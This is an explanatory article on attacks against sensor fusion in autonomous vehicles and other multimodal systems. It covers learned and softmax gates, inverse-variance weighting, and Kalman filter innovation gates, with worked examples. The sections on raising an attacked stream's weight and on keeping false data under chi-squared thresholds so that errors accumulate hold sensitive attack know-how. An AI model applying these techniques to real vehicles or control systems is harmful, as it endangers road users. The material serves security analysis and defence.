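# Attacks on Learned Gating and Confidence-Weighted Sensor Fusion

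## How fusion systems decide which sensor to trust

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate, such as the position of a ship or the distance to the next car. Engineers use it because different sensors fail in different conditions. A camera captures colour and lettering but needs light. LiDAR, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, works in the dark but cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one.

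Each sensor supplies a *stream* of data. A stream's *fusion weight* is its share of the combined result for the current input. Some designers fix the weights in advance. Others add a *gate*, a component that computes new weights for each input. A soft gate varies the weights continuously, while a hard gate keeps or drops whole streams. If a system has a gate, someone who tampers with a sensor may be able to change both the stream's data and its weight.

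### A blinded camera

When a car drives into low sun, glare can wash out the camera image while the LiDAR works normally. Suppose the camera branch of the system then estimates that the vehicle ahead is 60 metres away, and the LiDAR branch correctly estimates 20. With equal weights, the fused distance is 40 metres, which is far worse than the LiDAR estimate alone. Reducing the camera's weight to 0.05 brings the fused distance to 22 metres. But no fixed weight suits both glare and clear weather, because a permanent weight of 0.05 would waste the camera on every clear day, and the car needs the camera to read traffic lights.

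Experiments support this. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) damaged the camera stream of a simulated car, left its LiDAR clean and had it drive 36 routes. Their driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. Fusion with equal weights scored 14.7 and the damaged camera alone scored 18.4. That gap is within the spread of the runs, but adding a clean LiDAR at a fixed weight did not improve the score. A network that computed its weights from estimated variance scored 42.6.

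Results in fog are similar. *Adaptive Sensor Fusion for Robust Perception in Dense Fog* (2026) pairs LiDAR with a camera whose shutter opens for a few nanoseconds, in time with a laser pulse, so that most of the light scattered by the fog never registers. (This is called a gated camera, but the name is unrelated to fusion gates.) In fog with visibility under 50 metres, the camera alone detected vehicles with an average precision of 79.4 per cent, and the LiDAR alone with 69.5 per cent. Weighting them equally gave 74.8 per cent, worse than the camera alone, while adaptive weights gave 82.1 per cent.

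Poor visibility also causes problems on real roads. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an evaluation of Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. By July 2026, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency had upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of whether the software detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time. These crashes are evidence about cameras but provide little about fusion, because Tesla began moving to a camera-only design in mid-2021, as Just Auto reports, and such a design has no radar or LiDAR to which it could shift weight.

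### Where the streams meet, and how the weights arise

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual division of fusion methods by where in the network they combine the sensor streams. Early fusion joins raw data or low-level features before any joint processing. Middle fusion runs each stream through its own encoder, a subnetwork that turns raw data into features, and then merges the features. Late fusion keeps the streams separate until near the end and often combines finished predictions. An early-fusion network may have no identifiable fusion weights, because the balance between sensors is implicit in its ordinary parameters. Gates mostly appear in middle and late designs.

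One old method sets the weights by reported variance. Each stream provides an estimate and its expected error, and the system averages the estimates, giving more weight to streams with smaller expected errors. The Kalman filter, a standard navigation tool, does this while tracking a moving object over time. The general approach is called *confidence-weighted fusion*, which also includes neural networks that estimate their own variance.

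A learned gate replaces the fixed rule with a small trained network. The network takes in the features of the streams, sometimes with uncertainty estimates, and outputs a weight for each stream. If the last step is a sigmoid function, each weight lies between 0 and 1 independently of the others. If it is a softmax, the weights must add up to 1, so a stream can lose weight even if its own data has not changed.

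Cross-attention sets weights at a finer grain. It takes feature vectors from two streams and, for each position in the first, produces a mixture of features from the second, weighted by how well they match. A good match suggests that a feature is relevant, but not that the sensor is healthy. Tao and colleagues criticize existing cross-attention designs for basing weights on the content of the features, regardless of the physical condition of the sensor that produced them. In their test, the cross-attention network scored 32.1 with the damaged camera, well above equal weighting and about ten points below their own method.

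The last approach uses an *evidential network*, which takes in a stream and outputs an amount of evidence for each possible class. The system uses these amounts to compute class probabilities and an uncertainty value. A formula such as Dempster's rule then combines the outputs of several such networks, so that a stream with little evidence for any class has less effect on the result.

### Two designs from 2026

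In practice, designers mix these methods. AFW-Net, the network described in *Adaptive Sensor Fusion for Robust Perception in Dense Fog*, uses three of them in sequence. Each sensor's encoder produces features and an uncertainty estimate. A small network then computes a reliability score for each sensor from the averaged features and the inverse of the averaged uncertainty. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and a cross-attention layer then refines the fused features.

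No dataset has labels for how reliable a feature is, so the uncertainty estimate needs another training signal. AFW-Net uses two "teacher" networks trained in clear weather, one for each sensor. The training loss pushes the estimated uncertainty up wherever an encoder's features on a foggy input differ from the teacher's features on the clean version. A second loss term penalises large uncertainty, which stops the network from giving high estimates everywhere. The camera's share of the weight rises smoothly as visibility drops, from about 0.48 in clear air to 0.67 at 50 metres and 0.73 below 40 metres. When the experimenters removed the uncertainty estimate and based the gate on feature strength alone, precision fell by 5.8 points. They attribute the drop to the strong but spurious features that a degraded sensor can produce.

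In the same tests, the adaptive network scored only 61.2 in dense fog when an ordinary colour camera replaced the special one, while the LiDAR branch alone scored 69.5. So a learned gate may fail to discount a nearly useless stream even without an attack.

Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion, built by Tao and colleagues, estimates variance separately for every cell of the camera and LiDAR feature maps. A local gate shrinks the features in cells with high variance, so mud on one corner of a lens suppresses only the features from that corner. A softmax then divides the weight between the two sensors based on the variance in each one's cleaner regions. A built-in floor keeps each sensor's share of this weight between 0.15 and 0.85. The split between sensors seems to account for most of the improvement under heavy corruption. With both streams about half corrupted, the error in the planned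 path was near 1.3 metres with no weighting, 0.4 with the split alone and 0.3 with both mechanisms.

The two designs differ in how finely they divide the weights. AFW-Net uses one weight per feature channel for the whole scene, and a variant whose weights also varied by location scored slightly lower, 80.7 against 82.1. The designs may differ only because fog affects the whole scene while mud affects part of it.

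To train the variance estimates, Tao and colleagues wrote a program that damages clean data in thirteen ways, eight for the camera (including blackout, motion blur and local glare) and five for the LiDAR. It also records which pixels it damaged and how badly, and training raises the reported variance in step with the recorded damage. Under severe local glare, the reported camera variance rose about 23-fold, but the camera's overall share fell by only 0.09, so most of the suppression presumably came from the local gate.

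### Faults and attacks

Both gates learned from faults such as fog, dirt and missing laser returns. One of the thirteen kinds of damage imitates LiDAR jamming, but it uses a fixed pattern of noise, not one optimized to harm this network. Faults occur independently of the network and usually leave traces, such as blur or saturation, that training can associate with error. The gate works as long as that association holds, but an attacker chooses the input to target the network and can search for one that breaks the association.

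The line between natural interference and an attack isn't always sharp. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla et al., 2020), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes experiments in which laser beams blinded a camera completely for about three seconds. The effect on a fusion gate's input is the same as glare, so a gate that handles sunlight well has a fair chance of handling the laser.

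Subtler changes are harder. An *adversarial perturbation* is a deliberate alteration of an input that changes a system's decision while staying within a limit on its size. Modas and colleagues write it for a single sensor. If f is the decision system, x the clean signal and x′ the altered one, the attack succeeds when

f(x′) ≠ f(x), subject to D(x′, x) < ε,

where D measures how far the two signals differ and ε is the largest difference allowed. The altered signal must also remain a legitimate one, such as a valid image. Some perturbations are physical, like a sticker on a road sign. Others change the data after the sensor has captured it, which presupposes access to the vehicle's own systems, and researchers use these mostly to study and improve models. A result of the second kind shows that a harmful input exists. It leaves open whether anyone could produce that input from the roadside.

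The standard method for finding such inputs is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. The attacker chooses a quantity to minimise, such as the score of the correct class, and computes its gradient with respect to the input, which shows how to change each pixel to reduce that quantity. The attacker then takes a small step in that direction, moves the input back to the nearest permitted point if it has passed the size limit, and repeats. The quantity can also be a network's uncertainty estimate or the weight that a gate assigns, provided the attacker can compute or estimate the gradient.

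How easily an attacker can do that depends on their access to the system. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a *white-box* attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Such an attacker can compute gradients through the gate as through any other layer. NIST's definition includes *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. That is often enough to estimate a gradient. The attacker can also build the attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the target. *Gray-box* attackers fall in between. For instance, they may know the architecture but not the parameters.

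Attacks called "black-box" vary widely in how much effort they take. Zhou and colleagues use the term for attackers who blur the camera image, distort it with an extra lens, or add and remove radar points, without needing the model's parameters or gradients. Several of these changes look more like dirt on a lens than the output of PGD. A fusion network that withstands them has passed a useful test, but an easier one than withstanding PGD.

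The attacker in that study can also alter only the camera image or the radar data, never both. This is a *single-source attacker*, who can change one stream and leaves the others untouched. The usual security argument for fusion is that it provides redundancy, so an attacker who fools the camera still has to contend with the radar. That argument should be strongest against a single-source attacker, because correct data still enters the system. The general evidence on multi-sensor models is mixed, and NIST lists testing their resilience as an open challenge. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, counts the fragility of fusion among the problems that the field has overlooked.

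Tests by Tao and colleagues suggest that the new gates may miss some attacks. Twelve of their thirteen kinds of damage raised the reported variance at least threefold, but the thirteenth, a shift in the camera's colours, raised it by only a tenth. The shift was mild and may not have affected the driving, though the experiment did not settle this. The result does show that an input can change while the gate hardly reacts, and an attacker would look for such changes that also do damage. Zhou and colleagues propose a softmax gate as a defence but have not tested it. They note that an attacked sensor may remain highly confident while its output is wrong, so their gate would also take in a measure of how well camera and radar agree. As they point out, disagreement shows that something is wrong but often not which sensor is at fault.

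In the earlier example of the car with the sun in its camera, an attacker could also cause the false reading of 60 metres. Fixed equal weights give an estimate of 40 metres however certain the camera branch appears. A gate that detects the problem and gives the camera a weight of 0.05 lowers the estimate to 22 metres. But if the attack also makes the camera look reliable, and the gate gives it a weight of 0.95, the estimate rises to 58 metres. A gate that helps in fog or with a broken sensor may therefore also help against an attacker, or it may give the attacker more power than fixed weights would.

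## What an attacker gains when the input also sets the weights

According to Li and colleagues, the fusion process is itself an attack surface, from the alignment of the streams to the final decision. For a gate with two streams, a short calculation separates the effect of the false data from that of the changed weight.

### The two terms

Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of the two branches, which may be distances in metres or vectors of features. The fused result is

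z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂.

A softmax gate gives the streams scores s₁ and s₂ and turns them into weights:

w₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), w₂ = 1 − w₁.

Suppose an attacker makes a small change to stream 1, and the gate computes s₁ from stream 1 alone, so that h₂ and s₂ stay as they were. The change moves h₁ by dh₁ and s₁ by ds₁. By the product rule,

dz = w₁ dh₁ + h₁ dw₁ + h₂ dw₂.

The weights add up to 1, so dw₂ = −dw₁. The derivative of the softmax gives dw₁ = w₁(1 − w₁) ds₁. Therefore

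dz = w₁ dh₁ + w₁(1 − w₁)(h₁ − h₂) ds₁.

The first term is the false content scaled by the stream's existing weight, and it is the whole effect when the weights are fixed. The second term exists only because the gate takes the attacked input. It grows with the disagreement between the streams and vanishes where they agree, since moving weight between two identical readings doesn't change the fused output. The factor w₁(1 − w₁) peaks at 1/4 when the weights are equal and falls towards zero as either weight approaches 1, so a gradient-based attack gets little gradient through a saturated gate.

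Attention layers have the same structure. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the sensitivity of attention by a sum of two parts, one for the content and one for the weights, and with two weights the second part contains the same factor w₁(1 − w₁). A lemma by Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, covers any number of inputs. Carried over to a fusion gate that scores each stream separately, it gives

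dz = wⱼ dhⱼ + wⱼ(hⱼ − z) dsⱼ,

so what matters with many sensors is how far the attacked stream lies from the current fused result.

The attacker has to produce both effects with a single change to the input. Let a and b be the gradients of the two terms with respect to that input. If the change has Euclidean length at most ε, the largest shift in a scalar result is, to first order, ε‖a + b‖. The gate therefore strengthens the attack when a and b point in similar directions. When they oppose each other, the changes that best falsify the content also reduce the stream's weight, and the gate works as intended.

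The weight term can be small in practice. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) compared the two terms of the gradient in image transformers and found that the weight term was typically about 20 times smaller than the other. In the first layer of one object detector, it was only about five times smaller. But these gradients were measured at a natural image, so they are a poor guide to the effect of large changes. In *DRIFT* (2026), an adversarial patch was placed on a region of a robot's camera image that had received 1.7 per cent of the image attention from the word "bowl". With the patch, the region received 28 to 33 per cent, and the robot closed its gripper without approaching the bowl.

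### Twenty metres or forty

Suppose a car's LiDAR correctly measures 20 metres to the vehicle ahead, while an attacked camera gives 40. Equal fixed weights produce 30 metres. Now let the weights come from a softmax gate whose scores start out equal, and let the attack also raise the camera's score by 3. The camera's weight becomes

exp(3) / (exp(3) + 1) = 0.953,

and the fused distance is 0.953 × 40 + 0.047 × 20 = 39.05 metres. If the attack instead leaves traces that lower the camera's score by 3, the result is 20.95 metres.

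The derivative gives only a rough estimate for a change this large. It predicts a shift of 0.25 × 20 × 3 = 15 metres from reweighting, which would put the result at 45 metres, beyond either reading. The true shift is 9.05 metres, because the factor w₁(1 − w₁) shrinks as the camera's weight increases. A weighted average always lies between its inputs, so reweighting alone cannot push the result past 40 metres. To go further, the attacker has to falsify the reading more, and each extra metre moves the result by 0.95 metres at the new weights instead of 0.5. Under equal fixed weights, the camera would have to report 58.1 metres to produce the same result.

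An attacker can increase a sensor's weight without changing the fused output while the sensors agree. If the camera and the LiDAR both read 20 metres, raising the camera's score by 3 leaves the fused distance at exactly 20. Someone monitoring that distance would see no change until the attacker falsified the camera's reading.

Some depth networks use this rule at every pixel. *Sparse and noisy LiDAR completion with RGB guidance and uncertainty* (Van Gansbeke, Neven and colleagues, 2019) fills the gaps in LiDAR depth maps with two branches. One uses the camera image and the LiDAR points together, while the other uses mainly the LiDAR. Each branch outputs a depth and a confidence, and a softmax over the two confidences weights the depths. On the KITTI driving dataset, the combined output had a root-mean-square error of 810 millimetres, compared with 881 for the better branch alone. *RDFC-GAN*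 (2023) applies the same formula indoors.

These tests included no attacks, but the confidence maps suggest where the network would be vulnerable. The network gives more weight to the camera-aided branch where LiDAR points are scarce or wrong, such as at object edges. The two branches presumably disagree most there, which makes the second term large.

### What a low reported variance buys

The rise of 3 in the example was arbitrary. In confidence-weighted fusion, the attacker changes a reported uncertainty, and the weighting rule determines how much weight the attacker gains. That gain differs greatly among three rules in current use.

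*Dynamic Emotion and Personality Profiling for Multimodal Deception Detection* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines text, video and audio with weights proportional to 1/σ, where σ is each stream's estimated uncertainty (treated here as a standard deviation). The classical choice is 1/σ², the inverse of the variance, which *Acoustic, VOC, and Multimodal Stress Source Localization in the Internet of Plants* (2026) uses to locate stressed plants from sound and airborne chemicals. *URMF* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a network that detects sarcasm in posts with text and images, puts the inverse variance inside an exponential.

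Suppose two streams both report a variance of 0.5, so they get equal weights under every rule. An attack then lowers the second stream's reported variance to 0.1. The last column of the table applies the new weights to the earlier distances, with the LiDAR as the first stream and the attacked camera as the second.

| Rule | Weight of stream i | Second stream's weight | Fused distance |
|---|---|---|---|
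| Inverse standard deviation | (1/σᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ) | 0.69 | 33.8 m |
| Inverse variance | (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²) | 0.83 | 36.7 m |
| Exponential (URMF) | exp(1/(σᵢ² + ε)) / Σⱼ exp(1/(σⱼ² + ε)) | 0.9997 | 39.99 m |

(In the URMF formula, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the table ignores it.)

The inverse-variance rule minimizes expected squared error among weighted averages if the errors are independent and have mean zero, and the reported variances are correct. Weighting by 1/σ gives up some of that accuracy when the reports are correct, but a false report shifts the weights less. The exponential rule is harder to judge because its weights depend on the scale of the variances. Multiplying both variances by ten, to 5 and 1, leaves the weights under the first two rules unchanged but lowers the larger weight under the exponential rule from 0.9997 to 0.69.

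URMF's exposure therefore depends on the variances it produces after training. A weak penalty during training pulls them towards 1, where the weights change fairly gradually with variance. The network also joins the weighted features end to end instead of adding them, so the distance in the table illustrates the formula but does not predict how URMF would behave. Wang and colleagues tested URMF by replacing some of the images or texts with noise that was not designed to look reliable. Accuracy with unreliable images was 94.8 per cent.

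A false variance can also make the fused estimate look more certain than it is. In *ModTrack* (2026), a tracking system that combines several sensors, the inverse of the fused variance is the sum of the inverses of the individual variances, apart from an allowance for shared calibration errors. With variances of 0.5 and 0.1 square metres, the fused variance is 0.083 square metres, however far apart the two readings are. In the example, this formula puts the vehicle at 36.7 metres with a standard deviation of 0.29 metres, when it is actually at 20 metres. ModTrack would probably not fuse two readings this far apart, because it fuses only measurements that it has already grouped as one object.

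None of these rules helps if a stream fails without a rise in its reported uncertainty. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) compares fusion methods on two datasets when either the text or the tabular stream fails. Confidence-gated fusion had the same error as naive fusion in every condition, because the failed streams' confidence stayed high. With the text missing from the Reddit data, both methods had an error of 0.450, compared with 0.294 for an ideal choice of the best stream. An attacker may not need to lower a stream's reported uncertainty if that uncertainty would stay low anyway.

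A designer can also ignore the streams' own confidence estimates. *Geometry of Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system that predicts the next state and weights each stream by the inverse of its distance from the prediction. The method works in a learned feature space, but an example in metres illustrates it. Suppose the prediction is 21 metres, and the LiDAR reading differs from it by 1 metre and the camera reading by 19. The camera's weight is then 0.05 and the fused distance is 21 metres. Moving a reading further from the prediction reduces its weight. An attacker can still keep false readings close to the prediction and shift it gradually, a familiar problem with Kalman filters.

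### Score differences and independent gates

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(s₁) gives

w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))).

The weights depend only on the difference between the two scores. If the weights start equal, raising the camera's score by 3, lowering the LiDAR's by 3, or moving each by 1.5 in opposite directions all give the camera a weight of 0.953. An attacker can therefore get the same weights by making the attacked stream look better or the clean stream look worse. *CU-Net* (2022), another depth network, divides each confidence by their sum without the exponentials, so its weights depend on the ratio of the confidences. For the camera to reach 0.953, its confidence would have to be 20 times the LiDAR's.

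Average weights reveal little about how far a softmax gate can shift on a single input. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) reports that no stream in a humour classifier combining text, audio and video averaged a weight above 0.53 in any configuration. Yet on one plainly worded greeting, the gate gave about 90 per cent of the weight to audio. This was appropriate because the warmth was in the voice, but an attacker would want to cause a similar shift towards a stream that didn't merit it.

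Independent sigmoid gates behave differently, because their values g₁ and g₂ need not add up to 1. If the system sums the gated outputs, the effect of a small change to stream 1 is

dz = g₁ dh₁ + g₁(1 − g₁) h₁ ds₁.

The second term no longer depends on the other stream. Raising the score of stream 1 leaves the clean stream's gate unchanged, which is an advantage, but the term no longer vanishes when the streams agree. If both sensors read 20 metres and both gates are 0.5, the sum is 20 metres. Raising the camera's score by 3 increases it to 29.05 metres. The result can therefore fall outside the range of the readings, which is impossible with a softmax.

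Such gates usually scale features that later layers process, so the harm depends on those layers. *Adaptive Confidence-weighted Expansion for Trustworthy Multi-Omics Multimodal Fusion* (Raahemi, Sekhavati and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the features of each type of biological data by a sigmoid confidence and then concatenates them. A later layer that rescales the concatenated features could restore competition between the streams.

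*Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (2026) uses a gate that mixes in a neutral vector n₁ as a stream loses weight. Before any rescaling, the second term becomes g₁(1 − g₁)(h₁ − n₁) ds₁, so the attacker's gain depends on how far h₁ is from n₁ rather than from another sensor's vector.

### Separate and joint gates

So far we have assumed that the attacker can change only s₁, which is true if the gate scores each stream from its own data, as Zheng and colleagues' gate does. A single-source attacker can then change the attacked stream's content and score, and under a softmax, raising that score takes weight from the clean streams. But the attacker cannot change the ratio between the clean streams' weights. With three streams, w₂/w₃ = exp(s₂ − s₃), and neither score depends on stream 1. If the LiDAR had twice the radar's weight before an attack on the camera, it still does afterwards.

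A joint gate reads all the streams before it sets any weight, so an attacker who controls one stream can affect the weights of the others. *Towards Intelligent Speech Assistants in Operating Rooms* (2024) describes a system with three microphone channels, where each channel's sigmoid gate takes in the features of all three. Someone who controls one microphone can, in principle, open its gate and close the other two, or close only the more accurate of the others. The second attack works even if the false audio itself carries little weight.

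Some gates read all the streams without giving an attacker this extra reach. *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion* (Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues, 2017) describes a gate that reads a film's poster and plot summary together to predict its genre. For each feature, the gate computes a sigmoid value as the poster's weight and gives the text the remainder. The score inside the sigmoid is a weighted sum of features, so it splits into a poster part and a text part. This is equivalent to a softmax over two scores, each computed from one stream. An attacker who changes the poster cannot change the text's part of the score, but this separation also means that the gate cannot directly check whether the poster and text agree.

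The main security argument for joint gates is that, with a suitable structure, they can detect when the camera contradicts the LiDAR, which separate gates cannot do. But some joint gates compare only the confidence of the streams. *CRUISE* (2026), a fusion system for driving, computes weights from each sensor's uncertainty and the mean uncertainty of all the sensors. One sensor's false report shifts that mean, which affects the weight calculation for every other sensor.

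*Predictive Dynamic Fusion* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for such coupling. Its bound on the error for new data improves when a stream's weight falls with its own loss and rises with the losses of the other streams. Each stream's score is therefore the sum of a prediction of the probability it assigns to the true class and the other streams' share of the total predicted loss. A calibration step then shrinks the score of the stream with the flatter, less certain class probabilities, and a softmax turns the scores into weights.

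All three steps favour a stream that is falsely confident. Take two classes and two streams, each with a predicted probability of 0.6, and suppose an attack raises the first stream's to 0.99. A softmax over these probabilities alone would give the first stream a weight of 0.60. Adding the loss shares raises it to 0.79, and calibration raises it to 0.86, assuming the class probabilities match the predicted ones. The scores range from 0 to 2, so with two streams no weight can exceed 0.88. The coupling amplifies differences in confidence, which helps with the random noise and blanked-out text that Cao and colleagues tested but would also help an attacker.

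What an attacker gains also depends on how the streams are connected before the gate. URMF estimates each variance separately, but the text stream it weighs already includes image features added through cross-attention. Changing the image can therefore alter both variances, while changing the text can alter only one. In the depth network of Van Gansbeke and colleagues, the camera-aided branch passes a guidance map to the LiDAR branch, so a false camera image can affect the depth and confidence of both. The extreme case is *Unifying Semantic Priors and High-Frequency Traces* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images whose two branches process the same picture, so an attacker who alters the picture alters both branches and the gate.

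## False sensor data that passes the checks in Kalman filters

The weighting rules described so far combine readings from a single moment. A Kalman filter also carries its estimate from one moment to the next, so accepting a false reading affects how it handles later ones. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found that 14 of the 18 papers on localisation (finding a vehicle's position) by sensor fusion at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 used a Kalman filter.

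Engineers usually add a gate to a Kalman filter that rejects readings too far from the expected value. To influence the filter, an attacker therefore has to keep false readings within that limit. The amount of harm these readings can do depends on how the filter computes its weights.

### Prediction, innovation and gain

The filter stores an estimate x̂ of the state, which for a car includes position, velocity and orientation, and a covariance matrix P that describes the uncertainty of the estimate. The prediction step moves both forward in time:

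x⁻ = A x̂, P⁻ = A P Aᵀ + Q.

The matrix A describes how the state evolves, and Q is the uncertainty that the motion adds. In a car, this step uses accelerations and turning rates from an inertial measurement unit (IMU).

A measurement z then arrives, for example from the GPS receiver, with covariance R. The *innovation* r is the difference between the measurement and its predicted value, and S is the covariance that the filter expects the innovation to have:

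r = z − H x⁻, S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R.

Here H converts a state into the reading that the sensor should give. The filter computes the Kalman gain K and uses it to correct the prediction:

K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹, x̂ = x⁻ + K r, P = P⁻ − K H P⁻.

If the state is a single position and the sensor measures it directly, H is 1 and the gain becomes

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R) = (1/R) / (1/R + 1/P⁻).

The Kalman gain is the inverse-variance weight from the previous section, with the prediction as the second stream. With a gain of 0.25, the estimate moves a quarter of the way from the prediction to the measurement.

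The formulas for P⁻, S and K do not include the reading z, so an attacker who changes only the reading cannot change its weight, although they could with a learned gate. But many sensors report R with each reading, and a false R would change the gain. The attacker can also exploit the filter's own gate, which depends on the reading.

### The innovation gate

The gate compares the innovation with its expected spread by computing

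χ² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

and rejects the measurement if the result exceeds a threshold. For a measurement with one component the usual threshold is 3.841, which an honest reading exceeds 5 per cent of the time if its errors are normally distributed. For three components the equivalent figure is 7.81. Some systems discard a rejected reading entirely, while others still use part of it.

In one dimension, the largest offset that passes is √(3.841 S), and it moves the estimate by K times that amount. The table gives the result for two filters that receive GPS readings with the same variance, 0.03 square metres, and differ only in their prediction variance.

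| | Confident filter | Uncertain filter |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the prediction, P⁻ | 0.01 m² | 0.09 m² |
| Gain on the GPS reading, K | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Largest offset that passes the gate | 0.39 m | 0.68 m |
| Resulting shift in the estimate | 0.10 m | 0.51 m |

Greater uncertainty widens the gate and raises the gain, so the largest possible shift grows fivefold. Without an attacker, this is sensible, because a car's position estimate is uncertain when it leaves a tunnel and the filter should accept a large correction from GPS. But it also means the gate offers the least protection when the filter relies most on the incoming reading.

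### Attacks that leave the residual unchanged

Research on this problem began with electricity grids, where operators estimate the state of the network from many meters and look for bad measurements. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that a coordinated set of false readings can pass the usual check. The estimate in their analysis is static, which means that it uses only the current readings:

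y = Hx + v, x̂ = (Hᵀ W H)⁻¹ Hᵀ W y.

Here y contains the readings, v is noise and W gives the weight of each meter. The check looks at the residual y − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate fails to explain. Now let the attacker add a = Hc to the readings, for any vector c. The new estimate is

x̂ + (Hᵀ W H)⁻¹ Hᵀ W H c = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

y + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂.

The attack shifts the estimate by exactly c and leaves the residual unchanged. No threshold on the residual can detect it, because the false readings are the same ones that uncompromised meters would give if the state were x + c.

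Suppose three sensors measure the distance to the same car, and each reads 20 metres. Adding 3 metres to one reading moves the average to 21 and leaves residuals of 2, −1 and −1, but adding 3 metres to all three moves it to 23 and leaves no residual. To avoid detection completely, the attacker has to control every sensor whose reading would change if the state moved by c. A single-source attacker can do this only for quantities that no other sensor measures.

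A Kalman filter is harder to deceive than a static estimate because it compares each reading with a prediction based on earlier ones. A false offset stays perfectly hidden only if it also fits those predictions, which means it must evolve as the system would, so that cₖ₊₁ = A cₖ. For example, a false position can remain constant, but a false velocity requires a false position that changes to match.

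Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, extended the analysis to such systems. They studied a system with a Kalman filter, a failure detector and a controller that uses the filter's estimate, where the attacker controls some of the sensors. Whether the attacker can make the error grow without limit depends on the eigenvalues of A. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which one pattern of error, called a mode, is multiplied at every step. Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks*, give the condition for an attacker who can alter all the sensors. The error can then grow without limit, while the innovations change only by a bounded amount, if and only if A has an unstable mode that false readings can excite through the filter's gain.

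### How small errors accumulate

The attacker doesn't need a perfect deception. Innovations are noisy, so a small shift in them is hard to notice, and the filter turns each shift into a small error. Mairaj ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out how these errors add up. Let ε be the prediction error that the attack causes and Δr the change that it makes to the innovation. In a linear system with a constant gain,

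εₖ₊₁ = A εₖ − A K Δrₖ.

The existing error passes through A at every step, and the filter adds a new one. If Δr is constant and contributes an amount c to a mode with eigenvalue λ, the size of the error in that mode after n steps is

c (λ + λ² + … + λⁿ).

For λ between 0 and 1, this levels off at cλ/(1 − λ). At λ = 1 it grows by c every step, and above 1 it grows geometrically.

For example, the confident filter from the table has a gain of 0.25 and innovations with a standard deviation of 20 cm. An attack that shifts every innovation by 4 cm has c = 1 cm.

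| Eigenvalue | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.6 cm | 18.9 cm | levels off at 19 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 1 m | grows by 1 cm a step |
| 1.05 | 13.2 cm | 27.4 m | grows by about 5 per cent a step |

This barely changes how many readings the gate rejects. A 4 cm shift is a fifth of a standard deviation, and it raises the share of readings above the 3.841 threshold from 5.0 to about 5.5 per cent. That share stays the same however large the accumulated error becomes.

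Position on a road is a mode with an eigenvalue of 1, because a car that is a metre too far left stays there until someone steers it back. The middle row is therefore the most relevant for vehicles. In the last row, the attacker has to make the false part of the reading grow to keep the innovation's shift constant while the error grows by 5 per cent a step. Mairaj ud din and colleagues conclude that this makes the attack detectable, since the injected values leave the range of normal data. The attack still counts as stealthy under the condition that Miao and colleagues state, because the innovation remains small. The disagreement is over whether the monitor examines anything besides the innovation.

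The calculation also assumes that the attacker can keep the innovations small for every sensor that measures the drifting quantity. If the LiDAR is uncompromised, a false GPS position produces a growing LiDAR innovation in the opposite direction, and each LiDAR update pulls the estimate back. If each update removes 30 per cent of the remaining error, five remove 83 per cent. An attacker who falsifies a single sensor can cause a lasting error only when the filter gives the LiDAR little weight or rejects its readings.

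### GPS spoofing against Apollo's localisation

In 2020, Shen and colleagues found such moments in the localisation software of Apollo, the self-driving system that Baidu was already using for taxis in China. The software predicts the car's motion from the IMU and corrects the prediction with GPS once a second and with LiDAR five times a second. The LiDAR position comes from matching laser scans to a detailed map. Both corrections pass through a chi-squared gate. Baidu had reported an average error of about 5 cm.

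The attacker in their study broadcasts false GPS signals from a car that follows the victim. The spoofed readings have a normal reported uncertainty, so the attack does not depend on making GPS look unusually reliable. The attacker tries to push the position estimate sideways, so that Apollo's controller steers the car the opposite way to correct an error that doesn't exist. On a local road, a sideways error of about 0.9 metres takes the car off the road, and one of about 2.4 metres puts it in the oncoming lane.

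Shen and colleagues first took windows of ten GPS readings from a four-minute recording made in Sunnyvale, California, and searched, reading by reading, for the false position that would move the position estimate furthest. Still, 71 per cent of these attacks moved it by less than 50 cm. The gate limited the effect of the first false reading to 6 cm, and the LiDAR corrected most of that before the next GPS reading arrived. On an artificial recording without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate by more than 7.6 cm.

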